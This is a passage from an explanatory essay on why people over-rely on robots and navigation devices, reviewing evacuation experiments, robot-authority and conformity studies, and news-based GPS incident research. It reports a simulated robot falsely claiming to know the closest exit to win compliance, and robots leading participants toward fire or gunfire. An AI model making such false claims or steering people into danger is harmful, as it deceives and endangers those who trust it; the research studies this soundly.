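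The same researchers have tried to explain such findings with a theory in which trust depends on the risk a person accepts. They acknowledge in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2019) that some of their own experiments conflict with the theory.

### When a crowd runs the other way

In the staged fire, participants had no crowd to follow instead of the robot. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) added a crowd in an online simulation and varied what the robot told participants, as reported in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*. The robot first led each person to a meeting room by a roundabout route that included a figure eight around some office cubicles. An alert then announced an emergency, and a timer began to count down. Simulated people ran to the left, while the robot pointed to an exit on the right.

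Each of the 240 participants received one of four messages. The researchers compared them with people from an earlier experiment, which used the same virtual office but a robot that displayed no message.

| Message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None (earlier experiment) | 12% |
| "Excuse me, would you like to follow me?" | 22% |
| The same, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
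| The same, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

When the robot gave no message, 78 per cent of people followed the crowd. When it claimed to know the closest exit, almost as many people followed the robot as followed the crowd. Both this claim and the message "because I am an emergency robot" produced a statistically significant increase in the share of people who followed the robot, compared with no message.

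"Because I am a robot" is an empty reason, since anyone could see that it came from a robot. The researchers included it because of a well-known 1978 psychology experiment in which people complied more often with a request when it came with an empty reason. They state in their summary of the results that even uninformative explanations make people more likely to follow the robot. But the rate of following was only three points higher with the empty reason than with the bare request, and the difference between the empty reason and no message was not significant either. They acknowledge in their conclusion that the point needs more research.

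The robot's claim to know the closest exit was relevant to people in a hurry, but it was false, because the two exits were equally far away. People had a few seconds to decide and could not check it. In the table-turning experiment, a robot's claim to know the best way had no clear effect, perhaps because the robot did not say what made that way better.

A longer explanation did not help. In a second experiment with 120 people, the robot explained that it knew where the emergency was, had learned all the building's exits, and could use its camera to find the closest clear one. Thirty-nine per cent of people followed it after this explanation, compared with 42 per cent after the short claim, and they took about seven seconds longer to get out.

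Both exits were equally good, so following the robot did no harm. The experiment therefore measures how far a sentence can offset a poor record and the example of other people, rather than overreliance in the strict sense. The comparison with silence is weaker than the comparisons between messages, because the group without a message took part in an earlier study. In a pilot study, only 64 per cent of people rated the robot's guidance as bad, so its poor record may have been less obvious than the researchers intended.

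### Fire and gunfire in virtual reality

A false emergency in a real building is difficult to stage because people may panic and get hurt if it is too convincing, while the results mean little if it isn't convincing enough. Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) give these reasons for moving the experiment into virtual reality in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*. Their participants wear a headset, sit in a swivelling chair and use attachments on their shoes to walk through virtual buildings.

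In this early design, a real robot asks the participant yes-or-no questions to show its competence. The participant then puts on the headset and sees a copy of the room and the robot. The robot leads a tour of one building, where nothing goes wrong, and explains that the participant can leave by any exit. At the end, the participant chooses an exit and leads the robot out. In the next building, the robot makes two navigation errors, and then a fire or a shooting begins.

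In the fire scenario, smoke fills the building and simulated people collapse as the robot leads the participant through the hallways, away from clearly marked exits. The shooting scenario is much like the 2023 version by Holbrook and colleagues. That version adds two minutes of free exploration to the first tour, and it adds a large whiteboard to the room where the emergency begins so that a participant can hide without entering the hallway.

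The study that made the news in December 2026 simulated both a fire and a shooting, with about 300 university students. According to the South Korean news report *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (홍, 2026), the University of California, Merced, team copied its laboratory down to a red stapler on a desk. During the fire, a device around the participant's neck released the smell of smoke, and a heater supplied warm air. During the shooting, participants heard the team's recordings of screams and breaking glass.

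The robot took two wrong turns and admitted both. When the emergency began, it told each participant to follow it, and 59 per cent did, passing safe exits or hiding places as they headed towards the fire or gunfire. When the robot powered down instead, every participant fled to safety or hid. The robot's guidance therefore seems to have led most people into danger they would otherwise have avoided.

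Students were also more likely to follow a humanlike robot (69 per cent) than a plainer one (49 per cent). If the team divided the students evenly between these two robots and the one that powered down, each group had about 100 people. The true difference would then probably be between 7 and 33 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. 홍 also reports that people who already liked robots were more likely to follow one into danger.

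The study did not include a robot that made no errors, so it does not show how much the two errors reduced following. People might have followed a faultless robot at the same rate, 59 per cent, or at a higher one, such as 90 per cent. The robot's admissions of error probably did little to regain people's trust, since in the trust-repair experiment an apology worked only when it came with the new request.

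Relying on a robot can be dangerous when it tells people to stay, as well as when it leads them towards a fire. In another study from the same laboratory, more than half of the participants delayed their evacuation because the robot told them to stay, according to UC Merced's *How I AI*, a profile of Colin Holbrook, who runs the laboratory.

Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) report in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* that people grow more suspicious of a humanoid robot that makes errors, especially when it is an expressive conversation partner. This is compatible with the Merced result, since people may well do what a robot tells them in an emergency while thinking less of it. The situations also differ, because someone who is only talking to a robot has time to judge it.

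### Were participants only playing along?

The main objection to all these experiments is that the participants knew they were in a study. They may have felt safe, since no university would let a robot lead volunteers into a real fire, and in that case they risked nothing by following the robot. Or they may have thought that following it was part of the task.

The staged fire at Georgia Tech is open to both criticisms. The researchers had asked participants to follow the robot at the start, and participants could naturally have assumed that this still applied. The two people who stood beside the robot at the dark room until somebody fetched them behaved as if waiting for the experiment to continue, although frightened and confused people might also have stood still. In the emergency version of the mazes, where the program made it clear that people could refuse the robot, about half of those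 the robot had already failed did refuse.

The 2023 version of the virtual-reality study was designed to address the second criticism by letting participants roam freely and use any exit. If the later study kept this free-roaming phase, it would be hard to argue that participants thought the program would make them stay with the robot. Besides, 41 per cent of them did not follow it into danger.

But participants who were allowed to leave the robot may not have felt that they should. The robot gave that permission during a calm tour and said "follow me" later, in an emergency, so a participant could reasonably have thought the newer instruction replaced the older one. The cover story in the 2023 version was that the researchers wanted feedback on new campus buildings and were using robots as guides. Someone who wants to be helpful in such a study will tend to stay with the guide.

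The power-down condition addresses a different part of the objection by showing that people could find a way to safety and took the scene seriously enough to look for one. If they had treated the fire as a joke, some would surely have wandered about or walked into the flames to see what happened. But the condition does not separate trust from obedience, because powering down the robot removed its instruction along with its advice. A person who only wanted to do what the experiment seemed to require would follow a robot that said "follow me" and would head for the exit when the robot switched itself off.

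The 20-point gap between the two robots is better evidence against simple obedience. If participants followed only because they thought the experiment required it, the robot's shape should have made no difference. The gap suggests that they were responding to the robot itself, though they may have found the humanlike robot harder to disobey without being more confident in its route.

Testing whether people felt safe is harder, because researchers cannot put them in real danger. One approach is to compare virtual evacuations with physical ones. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* describes a preregistered study (one whose plan is registered before data collection) that repeated a real building's evacuation experiment in virtual reality. In both settings, people followed a robot to a room and read an article until a fire alarm sounded.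 The robot then tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit instead of closer ones they knew. People's exit choices, evacuation times and trust in the robot closely matched across the two settings. The researchers could also use the virtual data to predict how people would move through the real building, with an average error of less than half a centimetre.

This match is good evidence that a headset does not make people behave strangely, so critics cannot dismiss the Merced result just because the building was virtual. But the physical evacuation was also an experiment, and its participants could also have felt safe or obliged to follow. The match therefore shows that virtual reality can replace a staged emergency, but not how well either one represents a real one. A fire alarm during quiet reading is also much milder than a shooting, so the match may not extend to the more violent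 scenes. It also does not cover the online mazes or Nayyar and colleagues' simulation, where people sat at an ordinary computer.

In 2023, Holbrook and colleagues were planning to dress participants in a suit with 90 channels of electrical stimulation, so that a simulated injury would cause real pain. Participants would then risk pain by following a bad guide, though they would still risk much less than in a real fire.

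Given these replies, people probably did not follow the robots only to play along. But we can't infer from them what share of people would follow a robot in a real fire. It could be higher or lower than 59 per cent, because someone who feels real heat may look harder for an exit sign or may cling to the first guide that appears. Nayyar and colleagues expect empty reasons to have more influence under the stress of a real evacuation, but the COVID-19 pandemic forced them to postpone their planned physical experiments.

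### Mostly students, and mostly strangers to the building

Most of the 42 volunteers at Georgia Tech were college students, and so were the roughly 300 participants in the Merced study. Students may be more used to new technology than other people, and they may assume that a robot on a university campus has the university's approval. The online experiments drew on a wider range of adults, with average ages from 31 to 37, who abandoned or ignored the robot more often. This difference can't be attributed to age with confidence, because the online participants were also sitting at a computer instead of standing in smoke or wearing a headset.

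We also can't learn much from the experiments about people who know the building. The Georgia Tech participants had walked in through the marked exit once, a few minutes before the alarm, and the Merced students were touring a fictional building. An office worker who has used the same stairs every day for years has much better reason to ignore a robot that points the other way. A hotel guest or hospital visitor is more like the people in these studies, and may have only the exit signs to check the robot's directions against.

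## Why do people defer to a robot that says what it intends?

People often have good reason to follow a robot without checking its guidance, because checking takes time and a robot that has worked well so far is probably right. They go wrong when they keep following it after meeting a barrier or passing an exit sign. The best-supported explanation is that they believe the robot knows something they don't. Robots can also get people to obey orders they dislike, though usually less often than a human can. Wandering attention and stress are also plausible explanations, but the evidence for them is less direct.

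### When it is right to follow without checking

Suppose a robot's guidance is wrong with probability p, following wrong guidance causes a loss L, and checking costs C and always catches the error. Someone who follows without checking loses pL on average, and someone who checks loses C. Following unchecked is therefore the better choice when

pL < C

In an invented example, a hotel robot leads guests to the exit, and its route is wrong one time in 10,000. A guest led the wrong way would spend 10,000 minutes, about a week, in hospital. A guest who follows the robot therefore loses 1 minute on average (10,000 ÷ 10,000). Walking back to look at the floor plan takes 5 minutes, so the guest should follow the robot.

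Then the guest sees a barrier across the corridor ahead. Suppose a barrier is 1,000 times more likely if the route is wrong than if it is right. The odds that the route is wrong were 1 to 9,999 and are now 1,000 to 9,999, so p is about 9 per cent. Following the robot would now lose the guest about 909 minutes on average, so the guest should check the route.

It was reasonable for the guest to follow the robot as far as the barrier, but it would be a mistake to ignore the barrier and carry on. Much weaker evidence would also justify checking. Checking is worthwhile once p, the probability that the guidance is wrong, exceeds C ÷ L, which is 1 in 2,000 here. A clue just over five times as likely to appear when the guidance is wrong as when it is right would raise p that far. If the robot had already got lost on the way and p were 1 in 100, the guest should check even without seeing a barrier.

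Under the same rule, some people who look reckless are acting reasonably. If stopping to look around meant breathing smoke, C might be 1,000 minutes, and the guest should keep going even after seeing the barrier. Checking is also less useful if it catches only some errors, as in a building with no signs or maps. But in the staged and virtual fires, people could check by glancing at a marked exit, which takes almost no effort. Those who walked past one must have thought the robot very unlikely to be wrong, failed to notice the sign, or had some other reason to stay with the robot.

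### Believing that the robot knows more

A robot may have a floor plan, smoke sensors or a radio link to the fire service, and people cannot tell by looking. Someone who assumes that it does can explain away a contrary clue, for example by supposing that the robot is avoiding the marked exit because that exit is blocked. The clue then seems almost as likely if the robot is right as if it is wrong, so p hardly changes. After the staged fire at Georgia Tech, most participants said they had followed the robot because they felt it knew more than they did, or because they thought nobody would or could have programmed it to lead people astray.

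People may invent such reasons afterwards, so an experiment that varies what they know about a robot's opinion is better evidence. In *Humans Conform to Robots*, Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018) had 30 people play a card game with three small snowman-shaped robots. In each round, everyone chose which of six picture cards best matched a word, and could then change their answer. Half the participants saw the robots' choices before giving their final answer. In six of the 20 rounds, all three robots chose a card that was reasonable but different from the participant's.

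People who saw the robots' choices switched to match them in 29 per cent of those rounds, compared with 6 per cent for people who did not see them. When asked why, 69 per cent of the first group mentioned the robots' intelligence or the wisdom of the majority, and nobody mentioned pressure. When the word was "control" and one picture showed a hand holding a tornado, everyone chose that picture and nobody switched. Participants seem to have used the robots for information when they were unsure. Psychologists call this informational conformity, as distinct from normative conformity, which is going along with others to fit in.

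Social pressure may still have had some influence. People who saw the robots' choices rated the pressure to change higher than the others did, and those who felt more pressure switched more often. With only 15 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show how much each motive contributed.

The players also responded to the robots' mistakes. They switched again in 55 per cent of the next such rounds after a switch that turned out to be right, but in only 29 per cent after one that turned out to be wrong. Salomons and colleagues stress that 56 per cent of people who switched and were wrong never switched again. That figure is less impressive, since someone who switches at random 29 per cent of the time would not switch in either of two rounds about half the time. Still, the players learned the right answer at the end of every round, whereas a person in a smoky corridor may not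 learn that the robot is wrong until it is too late.

Deference also depends on the kind of question. *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks* (Hedrih, 2023) reports an experiment in which people conformed more to an AI than to a human when counting things, and more to a human when interpreting images. That pattern would follow from a belief that machines are good at questions with one right answer, but not from a general wish to please. People may well see finding the way out of a building as such a question.

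### Obeying a machine that is in charge

People sometimes follow orders they disagree with because they accept that someone else is in charge. A person may go along with a robot for the same reason, even while thinking it is probably wrong. In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter tell people to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6 per cent went on to the maximum voltage. That percentage depended partly on the experimenter's legitimacy, directiveness and consistency.

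Researchers at the University of Manitoba put a robot in the experimenter's place and replaced the shocks with a tedious task. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, participants renamed computer files for up to 80 minutes. They were told twice aloud and once in writing that they could leave whenever they liked. When they tried to stop, the experimenter urged them on, starting with "Please continue. We need more data." The experimenter was a man in a lab coat for half of the participants and a 58-centimetre Nao robot with a childlike voice for the other half.

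Two of the researchers report in *Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014) that the man kept 86 per cent of people working to the end and the robot 46 per cent. Many people argued with the robot or proposed compromises, then carried on. Some said afterwards that it might have been broken, but they had continued anyway. *Please continue, we need more data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) extended the work to robots with other bodies. About half of the participants kept working for a robot after saying they wanted to stop, and the robot's shape made no detectable difference.

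Later experiments gave less consistent results. A Polish team repeated the file task with Pepper, a humanoid robot (SWPS University, *When robot becomes boss*). *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) used fake shocks again, in a milder version with only ten switches. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) measured how long people kept practising a difficult search for military vehicles in radar images after they first asked to stop.

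| Task | Human in charge | Robot in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming files, with a Nao robot | 86% continued to the end | 46% |
| Renaming files, with a Pepper robot | 75% obeyed | 63% |
| Giving ten fake shocks | 90% pressed every switch | 90% |
| Practising a visual search | 21.5 more minutes | Just under 10 more minutes |

The equal result for the shocks does not show that robots have as much authority as professors. Each group had only 20 people, two of whom refused, according to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*. A true gap of nearly 20 percentage points could go undetected in groups that small. The ten-switch version may also be too mild to reveal a difference. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, found that 36 of 40 people also pressed all ten switches in an ordinary version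 of the procedure.

The search task is closest to overreliance, because participants had evidence that they didn't need the extra practice the coach requested. Every 25 images, the screen showed a score just above the pass mark, and in the last of its four requests the coach even said their performance was sufficient. People still practised for almost ten extra minutes when a robot asked, whether it was a Nao or a modified Roomba vacuum cleaner. Cadets at the US Air Force Academy, who are used to a chain of command, complied with robots for about as long.

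Another possible explanation is that these people were obeying a human. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes the Manitoba researchers as suggesting that participants may see a person, rather than the robot, as the authority. Somebody who keeps renaming files for a Nao in a university laboratory may be deferring to the university. If so, people could also defer to a robot in a hotel or an airport because of its owner's authority.

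A robot's advice can also be less persuasive when the robot is in charge. *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, in Popular Science, describes an experiment in which 32 people answered memory questions and puzzles, heard a suggestion from the robot Pepper and then gave a final answer. When a human ran the session and Pepper assisted, it persuaded people about 60 per cent of the time. When Pepper ran the session alone, it persuaded men about 25 per cent of the time and women about 45 per cent. Shane Saunderson, who ran the study, suggests that people did not accept the robot as a legitimate authority.

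Other studies found the opposite. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) calls the results on robot authority mixed, and cites an experiment in which people working with a human and a robot were more influenced by whichever had authority. Orders and advice may work differently, since a person can obey an order to keep renaming files without believing anything the robot says. The robot in the staged fire was labeled "Emergency Guide Robot", which describes a job as well as a role, so the label may have persuaded people mainly by suggesting that the robot was equipped for emergencies.

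### Letting the robot take responsibility

Milgram thought people obeyed because they came to see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes, which he called the agentic state. A similar change could make people less watchful when they follow a robot. If the robot's job is to evacuate everyone, a person may feel no need to look for exits. Colin Holbrook's laboratory is studying when people feel this way, according to UC Merced.

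In *Whose Job Is It Anyway?*, Hinds, Roberts and Jones (2004) measured responsibility and reliance separately. They asked 292 students to work with a partner called Chip to collect parts from drawers. Chip knew where everything was and carried the bins. Chip was either a man, a robot with a face, hair and clothes, or the same robot in a silver casing. A hidden operator controlled and spoke for both versions of the robot. The written instructions described Chip as the student's supervisor, peer or subordinate.

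The researchers built in five problems, such as too few parts of the right colour, and checked whether students failed to consult Chip when Chip had better information. They then gave every pair the same made-up scores and asked the students how responsible they had felt and how much credit and blame their partner deserved.

| Average rating | Human partner | Human-like robot | Machine-like robot |
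|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the partner, out of 5 | 4.73 | 4.60 | 4.42 |
| Own responsibility, out of 7 | 4.81 | 4.64 | 5.02 |
| Credit to the partner, out of 7 | 4.54 | 4.50 | 4.13 |
| Blame on the partner, out of 7 | 3.27 | 3.39 | 3.30 |

Students felt significantly less responsible with the human-like robot than with the machine-like one, and gave the human-like robot more credit. They felt most responsible (5.24) when the machine-like robot was their subordinate. But their reliance on the two robots did not differ significantly. They relied a little more on a human partner than on the robots, and that difference was statistically significant.

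Calling the robot a supervisor did not increase reliance either. Students relied on robot supervisors slightly less (4.41) than on subordinates (4.51) or peers (4.60), though the difference could be due to chance. They blamed supervisors significantly more (3.83) than peers (3.07) or subordinates (3.13), and gave them less credit. Hinds and colleagues compare this to the Dilbert cartoons, in which employees think their boss is undeserving. The task gave the robot supervisor no chance to show special skill, which may be why students had so little respect for it despite its title.

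These results are evidence that a robot's appearance can change how responsible people feel, but not that feeling less responsible makes people rely on a robot more. Across the whole experiment, responsibility and reliance were almost uncorrelated (−0.06). As Hinds and colleagues point out, a person can rely heavily on a spell checker and still feel responsible for the text.

However, the experiment was not a good test of overreliance because the researchers counted reliance only where Chip had better information. Relying on Chip was therefore usually sensible, and nearly everybody did. Students also rated their responsibility after seeing their scores, so their ratings may partly reflect how they explained those scores. Someone who feels less responsible might consult the robot no more often than other people but be slower to notice a dangerous instruction. Testing that would require a robot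 that gives bad advice when something is at stake.

### Treating the robot as a social partner

People may also follow a talking robot because ignoring it feels rude. According to the "computers are social actors" theory, people automatically apply social rules, such as politeness, to machines. The theory predicts behaviour like the arguments and compromises in the file-renaming experiment. In an earlier study by Saunderson, which Popular Science also describes, emotional appeals such as "I'll be sad if you don't help me with this" worked better than claims to be good at the task. Belief in the robot's knowledge does not easily explain that result.

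A human voice can also make a machine more influential. Schreuter, van der Putten and Lamers (2021), in *Trust Me on This One*, gave 163 people an online quiz with a virtual assistant that had no body. After each answer, the assistant gave a hint meant to raise doubt, after which people could change their answer. They changed it 19 per cent of the time when the hints came as text, 23 per cent with a synthetic voice and 30 per cent with a human voice. Only the difference between text and the human voice was significant.

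No group took the quiz without hints, so some people may have changed their answers simply because they had a second chance. That does not affect the comparison between text and voice. But a human voice may have made the assistant seem more intelligent rather than more like a companion. The humanlike robot in the Merced study, which more people followed than a plainer one, may also have seemed more intelligent rather than more like a companion.

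Experiments on peer pressure provide a stricter test, because the right answer is obvious and people gain no information by copying others. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the group about a third of the time. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with 60 adults, who judged the lines alone, with three human actors or with three small humanoid robots. Adults became less accurate when the actors gave wrong answers, but not when the robots did.

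The researchers then tested 43 children aged seven to nine. The children did make more errors when the robots answered wrongly, and 74 per cent of those errors matched the robots' answer. Their accuracy did not fall when the robots answered correctly, so the robots were not just a distraction. The researchers could not easily train children as actors, so they did not find out whether human peers would have had more influence. The children may also have deferred to the adult who had brought the robots.

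Vollmer and colleagues conclude that adults do not automatically respond to machines as they would to people. *Asch Meets HRI* (Bernotat, Jirak and colleagues, 2023) reviews similar experiments, one of which also found no conformity to a group of robots, while others did find it. In an online version with seven robots, about 48 per cent of the 119 participants conformed, less often in the second half than in the first. Roughly three quarters conformed in Asch's experiment. In another experiment, adults showed some tendency to conform when only one robot was present.

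Adults also seem to give robots less consideration than they give people. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* describes a version of Milgram's experiment in which a robot received the shocks and every participant went up to the maximum voltage. Politeness therefore seems too weak to explain by itself why most people would follow a robot towards a fire. It may have more influence on children, or when disobeying means openly refusing a request.

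### Accepting a plan that is ready to use

When a robot proposes a way out of a burning building, people can skip the effort of looking for one themselves. Someone who would have found an exit in ten seconds may never search for it, because the robot's plan already seems good enough.

The best evidence comes from the Merced study, where people found their own way to safety when the robot powered down. However, that comparison cannot separate the effect of the robot's stated plan from the effect of its order to follow. A better test would have the robot list the exits without recommending one.

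People may also defer more readily when a robot offers a plan before they have made their own. In the card game, people chose a card before they saw the robots' choices, and they kept it in 71 per cent of the rounds in which all the robots disagreed with them. In the evacuations, the robot usually offered a route before people had chosen one. The two situations are too different to compare directly, but perhaps people are more willing to defend a plan they have already made than to look for an alternative to someone else's.

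### Losing track while following

People who follow a robot don't need to attend to the route, so they may miss a sign or forget how they came in. Researchers have reported similar effects in drivers who use GPS. Students in Skitka's study made this kind of error when they missed events that their gauges showed.

A person who walks past an exit sign may have missed it, or may have seen it and given it too little weight. Researchers can't tell which happened from the direction the person walked, but a record of where the person looked could help. Inattention can't explain everything, because the two people who squeezed into the dark room during the staged fire must have noticed the couch in their way.

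### Narrowed attention under stress

Stress can narrow attention to whatever is most noticeable, which in an evacuation may be a brightly lit robot that is talking and waving its arms. An exit sign off to one side is easier to miss. Stress also makes people less able to compare options. Hinds and colleagues expected that rescue workers in a disaster might be too overloaded to monitor a robot's actions.

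The evacuation experiments give little direct support to the idea that stress makes people defer to a robot. If it did, fewer people should have given up on a failed robot in the emergency version of the mazes than in the bonus version, but more did. However, they chose before the clock started, so they had time to think. Stress can also make people head for familiar exits, which in the staged fire would have led them away from the robot. None of the experiments varied stress alone, so they could not isolate its effect.

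### People who expect machines not to err

Some people expect machines to work perfectly or almost perfectly, which psychologists call the perfect automation schema. These people start with a very low estimate of p. They should also lose faith quickly after an error, because it contradicts what they expected. One player in the card game fit this pattern closely. The player went along with the robots at first because "I thought robots would be good (at this task)" and later disregarded them.

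The schema, in which people expect a machine to be perfect, fits the maze experiments, where about half the users in the emergency version stopped relying on the robot after one failure. But in the fire experiments, some people kept following a robot that had visibly lost its way, which the schema does not explain unless they thought the fault was minor or would not recur. People can also rely too much on a machine without expecting it to be perfect, as the students in Skitka's study did.

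Knowing about the technology may make people less likely to defer. In the online quiz, people who said they knew about AI changed their answers less often than others. This fits the idea that people defer because they overestimate how much information a machine has, although the two groups may differ in many other ways.

Personality seems to matter less than one might expect. Schreuter and colleagues found no relation between how often people changed their answers and how they scored on a questionnaire about conforming in daily life. Among the 40 people with robot coaches in Haring and colleagues' first study, the more conscientious practised for longer (correlation of 0.37), but the more agreeable did not practise significantly longer. Perhaps those who complied were being diligent rather than trying to please the robot. The difference between men and women in the Pepper experiment is less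 reliable, because dividing 32 people by sex and by the robot's role leaves only about eight in each group.

### What a stated intention adds

Most of these explanations apply to any automation, including a silent autopilot or an arrow on a screen. They differ in how they affect a person's choice between following the automation and checking it.

| Explanation | How it affects the choice | Does it depend on a stated intention? |
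|---|---|---|
| The robot knows more | Contrary clues hardly raise p | No, but a claim to know can strengthen the belief |
| The robot is in charge | The person complies even if p is high | Yes, usually through a command |
| The robot is responsible | Checking seems to be the robot's job | No, though a command may strengthen the feeling |
| The robot is a social partner | Refusing feels rude, which adds to the cost of checking | Partly; speech helps, but so does a humanlike body |
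| A plan is ready to use | Looking for alternatives becomes optional | No, a silent arrow can also supply a plan |
| Attention wanders | The person misses the clue, so p stays the same | No |
| Stress narrows attention | The person misses the clue or has no time to weigh it | No |
| Machines do not err | p starts too low | No |

A robot's speech therefore matters most when it gives an order, makes refusal feel rude or gives people a reason to dismiss contrary evidence. In the simulated office evacuation, the robot falsely claimed to know the closest exit, which gave people a reason to ignore the crowd running the other way.

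A plain announcement can also make checking easier. If a robot says it is going to the west exit, a person can look for signs to that exit or notice smoke in that direction before setting off. They may have to follow a silent robot for some distance before they can tell where it is going.

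## What happens when drivers follow a GPS route?

Drivers who follow a GPS route usually get where they are going. They also leave the route on purpose, and complain that the device does not understand why. Occasionally they follow the route into a swamp, onto a railway line or off a broken bridge. One collection of news reports since 2010 includes 52 deaths, though almost half of the fatal incidents involved distraction by the device, which is a different problem from following bad directions. When the directions were bad, some people had a much better chance of noticing than others. The officers of a cruise ship had more than a day to discover that their position was wrong, while a driver in North Carolina had almost no warning.

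### How a navigation device chooses a route

GPS supplies only a position, which a receiver calculates from satellite radio signals. To choose a route, the device also needs a map, which it treats as a network of junctions connected by roads. Each stretch of road between junctions has a value, such as the expected driving time in minutes, and the device looks for the route with the lowest total.

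Suppose a driver wants to get home from a friend's house. One route takes 3 minutes to reach a mill and 2 more to get home over a bridge. The other takes 4 minutes to reach a church and 5 more to get home along a main road. The GPS program first continues from the nearest junction, the mill, and finds a route home that takes 3 + 2 = 5 minutes. It then checks the route past the church, which takes 4 + 5 = 9 minutes, so it keeps the route over the bridge. The problem is the same on real maps, but they have millions of links and need faster methods.

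If the bridge washes away, the best remaining route takes 9 minutes, but the device will keep sending drivers to the bridge until someone removes it from the map.

Because a GPS device searches for the fastest route, the roads it recommends are more likely than roads picked at random to have travel times that are too low on the map. If a good road looks slow, the device avoids it and drivers lose a few minutes, but if a bad road looks fast, the device sends drivers down it. A map with few errors can therefore produce more bad routes than one would expect.

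The device can also calculate a correct route to the wrong place. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 52 "Deaths caused by GPS"* mentions a couple heading for Denmark via Puttgarden, a town on the German island of Fehmarn, who mistyped the name and drove to Puttgarten on the island of Rügen. A British traveller ended up in a German place called Rome.

Errors in position are harder to notice because the device may hide them. GPS positions are slightly inaccurate, so the software moves the car's symbol to the nearest road on the map, which is called map matching. If a driver turns onto railway tracks beside a road, the symbol may still move along the road. Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, think this probably contributed to three incidents in which people drove along railway tracks and a few in which they drove on the wrong side of a divided road. All of these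 incidents happened in the evening, when it was harder to check the screen against the view outside.

### A collection of disasters from the news

Lin and colleagues wanted to know what such accidents have in common. They asked police departments in Minneapolis and Aachen and two US safety agencies, but none kept a suitable record. They then borrowed a method from public health, where researchers have used newspapers to study rare events such as collisions between cars and wheelchairs. They searched a news database for English-language coverage published since 2010 and found 408 relevant articles. After they removed opinion columns and repeat reports of the same event, 158 incidents remained.

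Two researchers with degrees in both geography and computer science classified the incidents. They first classified the same 40 articles separately to check that they agreed, which they largely did, and then divided up the rest.

Ninety of the 158 incidents were crashes. In 51 of these, the vehicle hit something other than a road user, often a wall on a narrow road or a low bridge. Another 26 crashes involved other vehicles and 13 involved pedestrians or cyclists. In 31 incidents, people got stuck, for example on a remote track. Twenty-five were long detours, such as that of some skiers who wanted to go to La Plagne in the Alps and arrived in Plagne, 715 kilometres away. In the remaining 12, people drove on the wrong side of the road or entered places where they were not allowed. Forty-four incidents were fatal. (The paper's text gives 45 at one point, but its categories add up to 158 only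 with 44.)

The articles contained enough information to identify a technical cause in 120 cases.

| What went wrong | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Missing or wrong facts about a road | 64 |
| Unsuitable route preference, such as "shortest" | 18 |
| Unclear spoken or displayed instructions | 18 |
| Confusion between places with similar names | 8 |
| Destination at the wrong point on the map | 7 |
| Road missing from the map or wrongly drawn | 5 |

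The maps nearly always showed the roads in the right places, but they lacked facts that would have counted against some of those roads or ruled them out. In 30 of the 64 cases in the first row, the missing fact was a physical feature such as a dirt surface or a narrow lane, and in 17 it was the height of a bridge or tunnel. A car can pass under a low bridge that would block a tall lorry, so the device also needs data on the type of vehicle.

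The table records only what the technology got wrong, not whether the driver could have known better, so we cannot use it to count cases of overreliance. Some of the cases probably did involve overreliance. One driver ignored a "Yield" sign at an unusual junction and hit a cyclist because the screen simply showed that she should go straight on. A woman who drove into a swamp said she had assumed the road was all right because she did not know the area. Other drivers had less chance to know better. At a roundabout at night, one followed an instruction to take the first left, but the first legal left was further on. She entered a motorway by its exit ramp and died.

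A British family with children was stranded for four days on a dirt road in Australia after heavy rain. They had followed their GPS because they thought it was showing them a significant shortcut. Like the people who followed a robot because they believed it knew more than they did, the family interpreted the strange route as a sign that the GPS had better information.

Distraction was a factor in 21 of the fatal incidents. In one, a driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map. Perfect directions would not have prevented deaths like this, so it is misleading to attribute all 52 deaths to trusting GPS too much.

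### Why the news reports do not give a rate

Lin and colleagues cannot calculate a rate of disasters per journey, because they have an incomplete count of disasters and no count of journeys. Newspapers may be more likely to report deaths and strange accidents than ordinary ones, but the collection misses accidents in which a driver dies alone and nobody finds out what the device was showing. About 97 per cent of the articles came from five English-speaking countries.

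The same gap affects comparisons within the collection. Where the articles made it clear, 78 per cent of incidents involved people from outside the area and 22 per cent involved locals. Lin and colleagues conclude that visitors are at much greater risk, but as they also acknowledge, people probably use navigation more when they are away from home. If u is the share of GPS journeys that take place away from home, then

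visitors' risk ÷ locals' risk = (78 ÷ 22) ÷ (u ÷ (1 − u))

Visitors would have about 3.5 times the locals' risk if half of all GPS journeys were away from home, but the same risk if 78 per cent were. Visitors are plausibly in more danger because they have less to check the directions against, but the collection does not establish this.

Comparisons with ordinary traffic accidents have a similar weakness. Single-vehicle collisions made up 57 per cent of the crashes in the collection but only 15 per cent of those in a representative US sample of police reports. Navigation errors may well cause more crashes of this kind, since a device without data on bridge heights will send lorries under low bridges. But a lorry stuck under a bridge is also more newsworthy than a dented bumper, so the difference may partly reflect which crashes make the news.

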